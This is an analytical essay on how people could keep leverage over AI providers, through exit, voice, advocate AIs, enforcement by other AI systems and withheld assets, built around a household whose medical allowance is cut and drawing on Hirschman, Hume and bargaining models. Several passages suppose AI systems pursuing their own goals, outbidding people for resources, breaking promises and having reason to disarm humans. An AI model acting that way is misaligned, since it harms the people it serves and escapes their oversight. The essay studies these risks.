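# Human leverage over AI providers through exit, voice and enforcement by other AI systems

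## People who depend on an AI provider they cannot hold to account

People have leverage over an AI provider that supplies them if they can make it lose something it values when it treats them badly. A provider here is whoever supplies people with goods or services that AI systems produce or run, such as income payments, housing, food or medical care. Today's providers are companies and states, and they still need people a great deal, as customers, workers, taxpayers and voters. Leverage is harder to secure in a possible future economy where AI systems do most of the work, most people earn no wage, and a provider has promised them a minimum of income, food, housing and care. That provider might break its promise and lose nothing.

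AI companies have begun to offer plans for sharing the gains from AI. OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) proposes a public wealth fund and fast-response safety net programmes, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Suggests Electric Grid, Safety Net Spending in AI Era* (2026). In October 2026 Anthropic pledged 5% of its shares to a public benefit fund, as Pollard and Grantham-Philips reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI outline plans to share AI wealth with public* (2026). The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (Phoenix), in *AI夺走工作前，七套分蛋糕方案已开跑* (2026), adds that the fund is a company Anthropic wholly owns, and that shareholders had yet to approve the transfer. It also describes a bill, introduced by Senator Bernie Sanders in June, that would require large AI companies to make a one-time transfer of half their equity to a sovereign wealth fund. That fund would pay Americans 5% of its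 value every year.

A company that changes its mind can redirect a fund it owns, unless the fund's legal terms forbid it, but it cannot easily take back shares that a public fund already holds. A later government could still use those shares for something else.

### A household and its medical allowance

Suppose two parents live with their daughter, who has chronic kidney disease, and AI systems now do the parents' former jobs. One AI provider supplies nearly everything the family lives on. It pays them a monthly income, houses them, delivers their groceries, and gives them a medical allowance of $1,000 a month, which covers the daughter's treatment. It promised all this in writing years ago, when it still needed customers, staff and permission to build data centres. It no longer needs these from people like them, and one month it cuts the allowance to $600.

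The provider saves $400 a month. In an ordinary market, a company that treats a customer this way risks losing the customer's money. Here the provider pays the family, so if the family leaves in disgust, the provider saves the remaining $600 too. The provider will be deterred only if it expects a loss that matters more to it than the $400. The same cut across ten million households would save $4 billion a month. It would also give ten million households a grievance, but that matters only if their grievance can harm the provider.

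### Companies and states, or the AI systems themselves

The story so far leaves open who made the cut. It could be a company or state that controls the AI, or the AI systems themselves, if they hold the resources, pursue their own goals and have no owner able to overrule them. Discussions of human power over AI often blur these two cases. Mohseni (2026) distinguishes them in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, arguing that if AI remains a tool, the people who control it are the ones others must bargain with, and everyone else's welfare depends on how much those people care about them.

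The household has some leverage over a company or state because it is made of people. The person who approved the cut can be identified, has money to lose and fears prison, and their colleagues may object or talk to a journalist. Courts can fine the company, and voters can sometimes remove the government. Even a very rich owner lives among other people and may care what they think.

If AI systems are the stronger party, much of this no longer applies. *Artificial Persons* (2026), a work of political philosophy, lists the features of human life that keep people roughly equal in power: bodies that others can hurt, a finite lifespan, an identity that persists over time, and the impossibility of being in two places at once. None of these applies straightforwardly to an AI system. Prison requires a body, and exclusion works poorly against an offender that can run a fresh copy under another name.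 On the other hand, an AI system might care about the household more than any board of directors would. An AI system is aligned to the extent that it cares about what people want, and an aligned provider would continue the allowance whether or not anyone could punish it.

Evidence from one situation therefore does not automatically apply to the other. When a boycott changes a company's behavior, it shows that the company wanted revenue or the good opinion of people it needed. AI systems that get their chips and power from other AI systems may have no use for either. Likewise, experiments in which AI agents punish one another provide little evidence about a company whose managers can order its agents to stop.

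Real cases may also fall between human and AI control. A company can keep its human directors formally in charge while AI systems make nearly all the decisions, too many and too fast for the directors to follow. The household would then face a provider whose directors can be embarrassed but can no longer find out why the allowance fell.

### Exit, voice and the power to impose a loss

The usual terms for the household's own options come from *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, the economist Albert Hirschman's 1970 book on how people respond when a firm, an organisation or a state gets worse. Exit means the family leaves for a rival provider or tries to manage without any. Voice means trying to change the provider's conduct while still dealing with it, through complaint, protest, voting or bargaining. Loyalty is an attachment that makes people stay with a provider that is getting worse. Hirschman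 thought loyalty could be useful because people who stay have a reason to speak up, and their staying gives the organisation time to improve. Political scientists have since modelled exit and voice formally.

Some people stay with a provider for reasons other than loyalty, though from outside they look loyal. For example, if a child's doctors and medical records are all with one provider, her parents may stay because moving would interrupt her treatment.

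Exit and voice give people leverage only if they make the provider lose something it values. If the parents write every day to a provider that deletes their letters, they are using their voice but have no leverage. Mohseni finds two sources of human leverage over AI. One is dependence, meaning the extent to which the AI needs people's cooperation to achieve its goals. The other is the harm people can do to it if bargaining fails. A strike draws on dependence, while disabling a data centre does harm directly.

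A sanction is any loss that someone imposes on a party for bad conduct, such as a fine, lost business, exclusion from a market, or a developer's decision to retire a misbehaving AI system. Third-party enforcement is when someone other than the injured party imposes the sanction, as courts and regulators do now. In an economy run by AI, the enforcer would probably be another AI system, such as a supplier's system that refuses to deal with any provider that has broken a promise to a household. The household would then need no power of its own, but it would depend on the enforcer noticing the breach, caring about it and being strong enough to punish it. Mohseni similarly argues that once people have lost their leverage, a law protects them only if an AI enforces it or if the AI it binds has the constraint built in.

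### Why institutions have needed people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes in detail how people could lose leverage without any AI system seizing power. The paper gives two reasons why economies and states serve people fairly well. People steer these systems deliberately, by voting and by choosing what to buy. The systems also depend on human labour and thought, so they have to keep people fed, educated and reasonably willing. Kulveit and colleagues think this second, implicit influence may be the more important one, and easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

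By their figures, labour in the United States has received around 60% of national output for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of it. They give the example of coffee. A person in a rich country can reliably buy a cup because a long chain of farmers, hauliers and baristas want to earn a living, and can pay for it because somebody wants that person's work too. If AI does the work, money no longer goes mainly to workers, and most people lose their say over what the economy produces.

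Deliberate forms of pressure weaken at the same time. If decent people refuse to work in an industry, it can use AI instead. Unions lose bargaining power when AI can replace striking workers, and a boycott is a small threat when the people taking part have little to spend.

States have depended on people for taxes, labour and soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues cite historical work that traces public schooling and wider political rights partly to rulers' need for skilled workers and willing troops. Police and soldiers come from the population, and they can refuse an order to fire on it. A government that taxes AI profits and polices with AI systems needs much less of this cooperation, and it may be able to detect and stop unrest before it spreads. Kulveit and colleagues compare such a government to oil-rich "rentier states", which can neglect their citizens because they live on resource income.

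Taxing the AI economy and paying everyone an income would solve the household's income problem, but *Gradual Disempowerment* warns that it would also give the state economic leverage over its citizens. The government would no longer rely on their productivity, while they would rely on its payments for everything. This reverses the old relation between taxation and representation. The household would then depend on one more powerful party that it cannot easily punish.

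Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than ever but command a shrinking share of resources and decisions. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs, for instance because AI systems outbid them for land and energy. Before the cut, the household is only relatively disempowered and might well call itself comfortable. The cut shows how close it was to absolute disempowerment, since it had no control over what kept it comfortable.

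This argument is about incentives. History can illustrate it but offers no observed case, because every society so far has needed its people. Parts of the argument are open to dispute, and Mohseni collects several replies. The economics writer Noah Smith argues that people could keep well-paid jobs even if AI beat them at every task, because the total amount of AI is limited. But he allows that if energy can be turned into computing, starving people and building more AI could be profitable. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, expects people's care for other people to give humans a lasting advantage. Another critic, Matthew Barnett, notes that an AI that no longer needs people also has less reason to harm them. Mohseni's own paper assumes, rather than proves, that human leverage declines as AI grows more capable.

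Democracies also offer something close to a counterexample, because they support many people who will never work again, such as pensioners and the severely disabled. But these people can vote, they have working relatives, and most voters expect to be old one day. Their treatment is encouraging, but it is weaker evidence about a society in which hardly anybody works than about one in which most adults do.

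### Hume's creatures without resentment

The philosophical version of the worry is much older. In *Of Justice*, a section of the *Enquiry concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), David Hume imagines a species of rational creatures that live among humans but are so much weaker in body and mind that they cannot resist us or make us feel the effects of their resentment, however badly we provoke them. Hume concludes that the "laws of humanity" would bind us to give these creatures "gentle usage", but justice would not bind us, and they could own nothing against our will: "Our permission is the only tenure, by which they hold their possessions".

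This follows from Hume's theory of what justice is for. Rules of property and promise have authority because they are useful, and they are useful only in certain conditions. Nobody needs them where nature supplies everything without limit, and they give way to self-preservation in a famine or a shipwreck. Hume thinks the stronger party also has no use for them when the other is too weak ever to trouble it.

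In Hume's case of abundance, a person who loses something need only reach out a hand for another just as good. An AI economy could be enormously productive and still not give the household that kind of abundance. The daughter cannot replace her treatment so easily, because her family has only $600, even if the provider has plenty.

Hume's account offers the powerless little protection. Zagorac (2015), in *Hume's Humanity and the Protection of the Vulnerable*, points out that on this view they can suffer inhumanity but never injustice. Zagorac also argues that humanity is unreliable because it "feels extensive, but acts narrow". Sympathy can reach any creature that suffers, but kind acts go mostly to family and friends, and often fail to come even there. Hume does recognise some duties of kindness, such as a parent's to a child and a rich person's to the needy. But he mostly treats generosity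 as admirable, and does not consider people wicked for failing to show it to strangers, such as the ten million households an AI provider might serve.

Annette Baier's *Hume on Resentment* notes how odd it is that Hume describes the creatures in social terms, with commands, obedience and possessions, yet denies that they belong to society, which includes only rough equals whose interests help shape its rules. The household could end up in the same position, with an account, written terms and a complaints address but no say in what any of them meant.

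The practical difficulty remains even if one rejects Hume's ethics entirely. Most people would say that the provider wrongs the family by breaking its promise, however weak the family is, but a right to the allowance does not restore it unless somebody acts on that right.

The three comparisons Hume makes next are more useful than the principle. He thinks animals really are in the position of the imagined creatures. Europeans were "tempted" to imagine themselves equally superior to the peoples of the Americas, and abandoned justice and "even" humanity, so the gentle usage Hume had prescribed failed in his own example. Women in many nations could own no property, and men, when united, had the physical force to keep it so. Yet Hume writes that women are commonly able to "break the confederacy". His explanation, which rests on their charm and address, is dated, but the case still shows that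 a weaker group can win protection when the stronger side does not stay united.

### Where leverage might remain

The stronger side in an AI economy might also be divided among several companies, several states or many AI systems with different interests. Two of the household's five possible routes depend on such a division because they need a rival provider or an outside enforcer. The other three rely on the household's own voice, an advocate AI (an AI agent that acts for and answers to one person), or a chokepoint (an input that the provider needs and can get only from one holder or one united group).

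| Route | What happens after the cut | What has to be true for it to work |
|---|---|---|
| Exit | The family moves to a rival provider | A rival wants them, and the old provider minds losing them |
| Voice | The family complains or joins a protest | The provider needs something from the people who protest or listen |
| Advocate AI | The family's own agent contests the cut | The provider has to deal with the agent, and the agent has something to bargain with |
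| Third-party enforcement | Other AI systems fine, exclude or refuse to trade with the provider | They can detect the breach and have a reason to act on it |
| Assets | People withhold land, energy, chips or another input | The holders stay united, and the provider can neither replace the input nor seize it |

Five very different kinds of evidence bear on these routes. Formal models can show the conditions under which each route would succeed, but not whether those conditions will be met. There are historical cases of weak groups gaining protection, though always from other humans, and each side needed things from the other. The 2026 boycott of ChatGPT and the protests over GPT-4o, an OpenAI model with devoted users, show how people behave towards an AI company that still depends on their subscriptions and attention. Experiments with AI agents come closest to the case in which AI systems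 are the stronger party, but humans build those experiments and can switch them off. Existing law and proposals for new institutions describe what a household could formally demand, but none of them settles who would make the provider pay the missing $400.

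## Theory of exit and voice applied to an AI provider

Hirschman wrote mainly about firms and public services that get worse by accident. Managers grow careless, quality slips, and some customers leave. Their exit reduces revenue, which alerts managers who would have wanted to know about the problem. The managers fix it if the loss is large enough to worry them but small enough for the organization to survive.

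The provider that cut the household's medical allowance already knows what it did, and it saves money if the family leaves. Companies that sell AI subscriptions are closer to the firms in Hirschman's book because they lose money when customers cancel. The people who boycotted ChatGPT in 2026 were relying on this. Mohseni also counts customers leaving among the sanctions that can restrain a misaligned AI.

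### Which customers leave, and where they go

Exit can fail to improve a provider even when the provider wants revenue. Hirschman noticed that higher prices and lower quality drive away different people. A price rise drives away customers who barely thought the product worth buying. A fall in quality may first drive away those who care most about quality, who are often the best at complaining. For example, when ambitious parents move their children to private schools, the public school loses its most effective critics.

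Something similar could happen with AI. A programmer who uses a model all day will probably notice that it has got worse before a casual user does, and can switch more easily. The users who stay are then the least able to judge the advice they get. Medical care may be different, because the daughter's parents will notice a decline in her treatment at once but can't easily leave.

A monopolist may be glad to see its critics leave. Hirschman's example was the Nigerian state railway, which stayed bad even though lorries competed with it. The shippers who would have complained most had switched to lorries, and public money covered the railway's losses. Open-weight models, which people can download and run without the developer, could draw critics away from an AI company or state in the same way. Most of the ten million households could not run their own systems, but the provider's most skilled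 and best-funded critics could. If those critics left, the provider would lose a few customers and face much less pressure.

Competition among several providers doesn't necessarily give customers more leverage. If three carmakers all sell unsafe cars, angry customers of each may move to the other two. Each company gains customers about as fast as it loses them, so none loses enough revenue to make it change. Three AI companies that all applied the same harsh rule to medical claims could trade dissatisfied families in the same way. Hirschman thought such customers might even do better with a monopolist, because they would stop shopping around and start complaining.

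People often use exit and voice together. *When AI Companions Disappear* (2026) describes Chinese users who lost access to their AI companions and responded with boycotts, bad reviews and complaints to regulators. One user hoped the company would reconsider if users collectively withdrew their support for long enough. Users of GPT-4o, by contrast, protested partly because leaving seemed impossible, according to *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026).

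### The exit, voice and loyalty game

Hirschman never specified exactly when a complaint succeeds. *An Exit, Voice and Loyalty Model of Politics* (Clark, Golder and Golder, 2017) turns his ideas into a game between a citizen and a government. The game assumes that the government has deliberately taken something from the citizen, which fits the household better than Hirschman's assumption that decline is accidental. The same game works with an AI company in place of the government.

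The family moves first and can leave, stay quietly, or complain. If it complains, the provider either restores the allowance or refuses, and after a refusal the family chooses again between leaving and staying. Clark and colleagues call staying quietly "loyalty", but in their game people do it because they have no better option, not out of attachment.

Besides the amount taken, which here is $400 a month, three quantities decide the outcome:

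- E is what leaving is worth to the family, compared with staying and accepting the cut. Suppose a rival offers a $900 allowance and moving costs the equivalent of $50 a month. Since the family now gets $600, E is $250.
- c is the cost of complaining, in time, effort and risk. Suppose it is $50.
- L is what the family's staying is worth to the provider. Suppose it was $700 when the provider still needed customers, and is $20 now.

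The table gives each side's payoff in dollars a month. Its last column goes beyond the paper, which assumes that L is always positive. There the provider gets nothing from the family and still pays the remaining $600, so L is −$600. (This counts only the medical allowance, and leaves out the family's income, housing and food.)

| Outcome | Family | Provider, L = 700 | Provider, L = 20 | Provider, L = −600 |
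|---|---|---|---|---|
| Family leaves at once | 250 | 400 | 400 | 400 |
| Family stays quietly | 0 | 1,100 | 420 | −200 |
| Family complains, provider restores the allowance | 350 | 700 | 20 | −600 |
| Family complains, provider refuses, family leaves | 200 | 400 | 400 | 400 |
| Family complains, provider refuses, family stays | −50 | 1,100 | 420 | −200 |

Working backward from the last move solves the game. After a refusal, the family would get $200 by leaving and lose $50 by staying, so it would leave. The provider can foresee this. If it values the family's business at $700, it gets $700 by restoring the allowance and $400 by refusing and losing the family, so it restores the allowance. The family can foresee that too, so it complains and ends up with $350.

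Now suppose L is $20. The provider would get $20 from restoring the allowance and $400 from refusing, so it would refuse. The family expects this and leaves at once without complaining. It has the same rival offer as before and is just as free to leave, but that no longer influences the provider.

In the last column, the provider wants the family to leave. The difference between restoring the allowance and losing the family is now $1,000 a month, the full original allowance. Such a provider might cut the allowance to drive people out.

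A provider that needs the family can still ignore its complaints if the family can't leave. Suppose no rival offers the daughter's treatment, so that leaving would be worse than accepting the cut. The family will then stay whatever happens, and the provider that values its custom at $700 can refuse and collect $1,100. The paper's central result is therefore that a complaint succeeds only if the citizen can credibly leave and the government values the citizen's staying more than what it took. In the paper's notation, E must be above zero and L above the amount taken.

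Complaining must also be worth more to the family than leaving. If the rival's offer made leaving worth $375, the family would leave without complaining, even though the provider would have given in, because a successful complaint would bring the family only $350.

When L is $20, leaving still recovers $250 of the $400 the family lost. But that money comes from a rival that wants the family. If no provider needs people, a rival has little reason to offer $900, unless it cares about them or somebody pays it to take them. E and L are separate quantities in the game, but in an AI economy they could easily fall together.

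### What silence reveals about a provider

Clark and colleagues extend the game by letting the government decide at the start whether to take anything. A government that depends on citizens who can leave takes nothing from them, so they never have to complain. The loudest protesters may therefore have less power than people who never protest. As an example of this quiet power, Clark and colleagues cite the Wallenberg family, which reportedly controlled 40% of the Swedish stock market in the late 1990s.

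Citizens' silence can also mislead observers about how much a government depends on them. Before 1989 most observers thought the East German regime was stable and fairly independent of its citizens. Then Hungary opened its border with Austria, which let East Germans leave, and crowds began to protest in Leipzig and East Berlin. The ruling party responded by opening the Berlin Wall. Clark and colleagues conclude that the regime had depended on its people all along and could ignore them only while they could not leave. An AI provider's customers might likewise be quiet because they cannot leave, even if the company depends heavily on them. Finding out whether it does would require looking at where its money, labour and permissions come from.

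People who can't leave may benefit when the government doesn't know this. In one version of the game, a government that is unsure who can leave may give in to everyone who complains, in case their threat to leave is real. Clark and colleagues therefore advise people who can't leave not to reveal it. The household would find this hard, because its provider holds the daughter's medical records and knows the family's income, address and spending. An AI system could use this information to estimate whether the family is bluffing.

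The paper also uses the game to explain why oil money tends to keep authoritarian governments in power. But oil did not undermine democracy in Norway, Canada, Britain or the United States. Clark and colleagues say this is because those countries already had strong democratic institutions when the money came. The household's best time to secure its allowance was therefore while the provider still needed people like them. The precedent is imperfect, because even with oil money, Norway's government still needs Norwegians to run its hospitals and police its streets.

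*Position* (2026), a paper proposing a tax on the units of text that AI models process, also argues for acting early, before governments lose their reason to serve citizens. But it overstates the evidence by listing Saudi Arabia and Oman among countries where most citizens live in abject poverty. Many Saudis and Omanis live comfortably but have little say in how they are governed, which is closer to the household's position before the cut.

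### Can people gain power by having no way out?

*Taking Voice Seriously*, a reflection on Hirschman's book fifty years after it appeared, argues that Clark and colleagues' game leaves out the most important part of politics, which is how people organise themselves. Clark and colleagues assume that people have already solved this problem or never had it. But people are more likely to organise when they can't escape. If a dictator multiplies the price of water by five, nobody can stop drinking it, so each person has reason to expect that others will join a protest.

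On this view, governments respond best when leaving is either very easy or impossible. In between, exit is too difficult to be a good threat, but the option still draws people away from collective action. A market with three or four AI providers could be in this middle range. A family might spend months comparing allowances and applying to a rival when it could have been organising with its neighbours.

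The article also points out that complaints carry information. Governments often don't know how a policy affects people, and even a greedy ruler wants to know when taxes are about to ruin the farmers who pay them. Similarly, if a software error had led an AI company to cut the allowance, the company might restore it immediately after a complaint. Voice would then work without any threat, as long as the company cared about the mistake or lost something by it.

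This is a good objection to the claim that voice never works without exit, but it is weaker when a provider has cut a household's allowance on purpose. The article accepts that if the two sides want opposite things and the government is fully informed, an organised group still has to threaten something, such as rebellion or defeat at the next election. A provider that needs neither votes nor obedience can ignore both threats, so although being trapped may bring ten million households together, they still have nothing the provider wants.

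### Why one family's exit hardly counts

Suppose the provider now applies one rule to all ten million households, instead of dealing with one family at a time, and values each household's business at $700 a month. The cut saves it $4 billion a month, so about 5.7 million households would have to be ready to leave before it did better by restoring everyone's allowance. Each family can see that its own choice makes almost no difference, and that it would get the restored allowance even if it left the protesting to others.

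The provider can make protest harder by offering the full allowance only to families that are about to leave. AI would make it easy to write a separate offer for each household. The people with the best alternatives would get their money back and lose their reason to protest. Merchants who organised embargoes also had to contend with the temptation to make private deals. Clark and colleagues mention a political case in Mexico, where governments between 1876 and 1929 preyed on the general population but served industries whose skilled people had other options.

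*Divide-and-Conquer Dynamics in AI-Driven Disempowerment* (Park and Tegmark, 2023) is an early formal account of why people fail to unite against AI companies. Park and Tegmark were thinking of workers, at a time when artists had begun to lose income to image generators and people in other professions were waiting to see what would happen.

Park and Tegmark's model has two sides, one trying to restrict AI that replaces people and the other promoting it. Each side is split into one or more groups, which fight a series of battles. A group's chance of winning a battle depends on its size compared with the opposing group. Splitting gives a side more lines of defence but makes each one weaker. Suppose the AI side is united and twice as strong as its opponents. By the paper's formula, the opponents win a third of the time if they are united, 24% of the time if they split in two, and about 5% of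 the time if they split into ten. Park and Tegmark prove that complete unity is best against any sufficiently strong opponent.

Uniting has a price, however, and every member must agree to pay it. Say it costs a neighbouring household $500 to join the first family, and victory would be worth $400 a month to the neighbour. Merging two groups into one raises the chance of victory by about 9.5 percentage points. If the neighbour discounts the future by about 1% a month, joining is worth roughly $3,800, and they join. If they discount it by about 10% a month, joining is worth only about $360, and they refuse. (One sentence in the paper gets this effect backwards, but the formula is clear.)

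Park and Tegmark call the second neighbour myopic. A naive neighbour underestimates the harm. If they think there is only one chance in ten that the cut will reach them, victory seems worth only $40 a month, so they also refuse, even if they are patient. Other people hold back because they expect to gain if the AI side wins, think resistance is hopeless, or think their own side will win anyway.

Requiring everyone to agree simplifies the mathematics, but it removes the usual free-rider problem. A single refusal prevents unity, so nobody can benefit from it without contributing. Real movements can go ahead without some of their members, and ten million households would not all agree.

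Park and Tegmark's historical evidence is also thin. They chose examples that fit the model, including Napoleon's Italian campaign and the packaging industry's promotion of anti-littering campaigns. Their most relevant case is the 2023 Hollywood writers' strike, which won protections against AI after 146 days. Justine Bateman, a member of the writers' and actors' unions, warned then that they would never again be in such a strong position. The writers won while studios still needed their scripts, so the strike also fits the game Clark and colleagues describe.

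### Doubt about who is next

In Park and Tegmark's model, people who would gain from victory refuse to unite because they are impatient or mistaken. Che, Huang and Lim (2026), in *First They Came for the Others*, show that patient people who make no mistakes can also refuse. Their theory is about aggression in general, not AI. An attacker strikes one victim, and a second possible victim has to guess whether the attacker has a special reason for choosing the first or is starting a wider campaign.

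Suppose the provider cuts allowances only for children with kidney disease, and a neighbour's son has asthma. Losing an allowance costs a household $400, and fighting the cut costs $80, win or lose. The provider would beat one household 90% of the time, but two together only 30% of the time. On average, fighting alone costs $440, more than the $400 lost by giving in, while fighting together costs each household $200. The neighbour should therefore join if the chance that their son is next is above one half. If the chance is lower, they can reasonably stay out, and the first family, knowing this, gives in.

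The neighbour may be less likely to help when the cut does the provider more harm. Che and colleagues assume that only the attacker knows its gain from each victim, but that the first victim is known to be the more valuable target. In the simplest case, every such pair of gains is equally likely and the provider expects the first family to give in. If the harm from a cut, such as bad publicity, equals a fifth of the largest possible gain, the chance that the neighbour is next is two thirds. If it equals half, the chance falls to one third, because a provider willing to accept that much harm probably had an unusual reason to target the first family. Public outrage may therefore prevent some cuts but make the remaining ones look like special cases.

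The provider can encourage this belief by announcing a review of kidney treatment only. The first family can respond with evidence that the same review will soon extend to asthma treatment. The households could also promise in advance to support one another, as countries do in defence treaties, if they would lose something by breaking the promise.

A provider that harms everyone at once no longer benefits from this doubt. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) suggests that people who lose their jobs to AI could form an organised bloc opposed to AI companies and those who depend on AI. It cites hunger strikes, attempts to corrupt training data and union bargaining as early signs. These examples show that some people will make large sacrifices to resist, but they don't show that resistance on a larger scale would work.

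Che and colleagues assume that resistance would succeed if the victims stand together. But if the provider needs nothing from either household and defeats the two together as often as it defeats one alone, joint resistance costs each household $440 on average, and even a household that is certain to be the next target does better by giving in.

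## A bargaining model of leverage when AI no longer needs people

The exit and voice game takes the value of a family's staying as given, at $700 in one case and $20 in another. Mohseni's model, from November 2026, deals with the basis of that value, namely how much AI needs people and what they can still obtain once it needs them very little. The two parties are the whole human population and all the AI systems in use. Most of the results treat the AI systems as a single party with goals of its own, but the same equations can describe bargaining with a company or state that controls the AI.

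### How the model works

The two sides divide a fixed stock of resources, such as land, energy and materials. People get a share x, between 0 and 1, and the AI gets the rest. Six other quantities matter:

- θ is the AI's independence, meaning the fraction of its full productivity that it keeps without people's help. At 0 it can produce nothing without them, and at 1 it doesn't need them at all.
- x̄ is the share that sustains human labour, institutions and infrastructure. The AI gets people's help only if they receive at least this much.
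- x_h is the share that leaves people as well off as they were before AI.
- γ is the loss people can impose on the AI if bargaining fails, as a fraction of the most it could ever produce.
- δ is the fraction of their pre-AI welfare that people lose if bargaining fails.
- p is the AI's bargaining power, between 0 and 1. It covers advantages such as patience and speed.

People may need much less than the whole stock of resources to live as well as they did before AI, because AI makes the resources they hold more productive. Mohseni writes people's welfare as 1 − e^(−sx), where x is the share of resources they hold and s is the productivity of those resources. Before AI, people held everything (x = 1) and s was 1, so their welfare was about 0.63. With AI, they reach the same welfare with a share of x_h = 1/s. If AI makes resources ten times as productive, people can live as well as before on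 a tenth of them (s = 10, x_h = 0.1).

The AI's output is proportional to the resources it keeps. It works at full productivity if people get at least x̄, and at a fraction θ of that if they get less. This all-or-nothing threshold is crude, because a real provider might need ten thousand technicians but have no use for the ten million households.

### Why people may accept less than they had before AI

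Each side's disagreement point is what it is left with if bargaining fails. Neither side will accept less than that, but bargaining theory doesn't require it to match what the side had before the two met.

Before AI, the daughter's parents paid for her treatment out of their wages. Rejecting the provider's $600 now wouldn't get them their jobs back. Suppose a charity would give them $200 worth of treatment if they refused. Any offer above $200 is then better than refusing, so the family could freely accept $250 and still be much worse off than before AI existed.

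In the model, people's disagreement point is (1 − δ) times their pre-AI welfare. It can fall without violence if AI systems outbid people for land and energy, which leaves people with less if bargaining fails. A commenter on Barnett's *Consider granting AIs freedom* (2024), an essay in favour of legal rights for AI systems, described an extreme case in which people had nothing left to offer and no means of fighting. The bargain that both sides preferred to war could then be one in which people gave up everything they owned in return for a painless death.

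Mohseni uses a standard solution, based on John Nash's work, to predict which acceptable agreement the two sides will reach. The solution is the share that maximises the product of the two sides' gains over their disagreement points, with each gain weighted by that side's bargaining power.

### What exchange alone can achieve

Suppose the AI doesn't care about people and they can't harm it. With all the resources and full human help it would produce 100 units a month, and θ is 0.7. If it refuses to deal with people and keeps all the resources, it produces 70. If it gives them a share x of the resources in return for their help, it produces 100 × (1 − x), which is more than 70 only when x is below 0.3. In general, the largest share such an AI would give up is 1 − θ.

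People need a share above x_h to be better off than before AI, and a share of at least x̄ to keep supplying their help. A deal that benefits both sides is possible only while θ is below 1 minus the larger of those two shares. If x_h is 0.1 and x̄ is 0.05, that limit is 0.9. If x̄ were 0.2 instead, the limit would be 0.8, because the AI couldn't get any help for a smaller share.

Capability doesn't appear in this condition because an AI ten times as capable gains ten times as much from people's help but also produces ten times as much without them. Mohseni therefore recommends monitoring how much of the labour, chips and power behind AI still requires people, as well as how capable the AI is.

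The two sides may not reach a deal that benefits both, even when one exists. Suppose θ is 0.5, so the AI would lose half its productivity without people. Suppose also that people would lose half their pre-AI welfare if bargaining failed, and that they need a share of 0.1 to be as well off as before. The AI would be willing to give them up to 0.5. With equal bargaining power, people get about 0.18 in the model, well above what they need. If the AI's bargaining power is 0.9, they get less than 0.08. As it approaches 1, their share falls toward 0.05, the minimum that keeps them working.

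Mohseni solved the model for 16,384 combinations of values and found that a deal benefiting both sides was possible in 62% of them. If the AI didn't care about people, the two sides reached such a deal in only 37%, and the AI's bargaining power explains the difference. These figures depend on the ranges Mohseni chose, so they aren't forecasts. Mohseni also traces one path along which AI becomes more capable, more independent and better at bargaining together. On that path, such a deal stays possible until θ reaches about 0.67, but people fall below their pre-AI welfare once θ reaches about 0.34. If this is even roughly right, people could be worse off than before AI while AI still needed them a great deal.

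### Rival AIs and the power to impose losses

Competition among AI systems can give people the full value of their help. Suppose several systems with different owners or goals all want people's help, and people can work with only one of them. The winner gets full productivity, while the others get only a fraction θ of it. Each raises its bid until winning is worth no more than losing, which happens when people's share reaches 1 − θ. That share still shrinks as AI becomes more independent and θ rises.

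This result assumes that the AI systems compete. Mohseni notes that copies of one model, or several models run by one developer, might bargain as a single party. People can also undercut one another, which lowers what they receive.

When exchange isn't enough, people need a way to impose a loss on the AI if bargaining fails. This lowers the AI's disagreement point by γ, so the most it will give up rises from 1 − θ to 1 − θ + γ. That maximum has to exceed x_h. The table shows the results for x_h = 0.1 and x̄ = 0.05.

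| AI's independence, θ | Most that rival AIs would bid | Loss people must be able to impose, γ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | None |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | More than 0 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | More than 0.05 |
| 1 | 0 | More than 0.1 |

At a θ of 0.95, people still contribute something and rivals still compete for it, but the highest bid is half of what people need. To get enough, people must be able to destroy or withhold more than 5% of what the AI could produce at its best. That threshold rises to 10% when θ reaches 1. Exceeding the threshold makes an adequate deal possible, but a strong bargainer could still push people into accepting less than they need.

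The threat also has to grow as the AI becomes more productive. If people can disable data centres that account for 20% of the AI's potential output, γ is 0.2, which is more than enough. If the AI then becomes ten times as productive and people can still do only the same damage, γ falls to 0.02. A relationship that rests entirely on such a threat is also unfriendly, since the AI would do better if people didn't exist and has a reason to disarm them.

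People don't have to do the damage themselves. Mohseni counts institutions that make conflict damaging for the stronger side as part of γ, so a fine or a trade embargo could protect the household just as sabotage could. But the fine or embargo would have to take away a large enough part of what the provider can produce.

### Would comparative advantage keep people valuable?

Noah Smith's case for lasting, well-paid human jobs rests on comparative advantage. *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, an essay he wrote in 2024 and reposted with clarifications in 2026, illustrates the idea with an example. Suppose a certain amount of computing power can produce $1,000 of value in an hour as a doctor, while a human doctor produces $200. If the same computing power could produce $2,000 as an electrical engineer, using it to see patients gives up $1,000 of value. It makes sense to leave the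 patients to the human, who has a comparative advantage in medicine even though the AI is five times better at it.

This argument still holds if AI becomes cheaper. However much computing power there is, somebody has to choose what to use it for, and a richer society has more valuable uses for it.

But the argument requires a limit on AI that isn't also a limit on people. Chips are such a limit, but energy and land are not, because people need them too. Smith's own example is the horse, which was still good at pulling things after the motor vehicle arrived. Owners got rid of their horses because stabling and caring for them had become a poor use of land and labour. In the 2026 version of the essay, Smith calls for laws to stop data centres from taking too much of the energy and land that people need. In *Banning data centers would blow up the U.S. economy*, also from 2026, Smith writes that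 data centres already use more than 7% of American electricity, and suggests either sharing out the income from AI or reserving enough natural resources for people.

Comparative advantage doesn't determine how much people will be paid, either. Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, considers AI that can replace people in every job. If such AI multiplies while land stays fixed, each additional worker, human or not, eventually adds less to output, and wages fall. In an economy of humans alone, wages can't stay below subsistence for long, because workers die and labour becomes scarce. Once AI can do the work, wages can fall to the cost of running the AI, which may be less than the cost of feeding a person. Barnett puts the chance of human wages falling below subsistence at about one in three within 20 years and two in three within 100. These are guesses about wages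 only, and Barnett stresses that people might still live well on dividends, welfare or charity.

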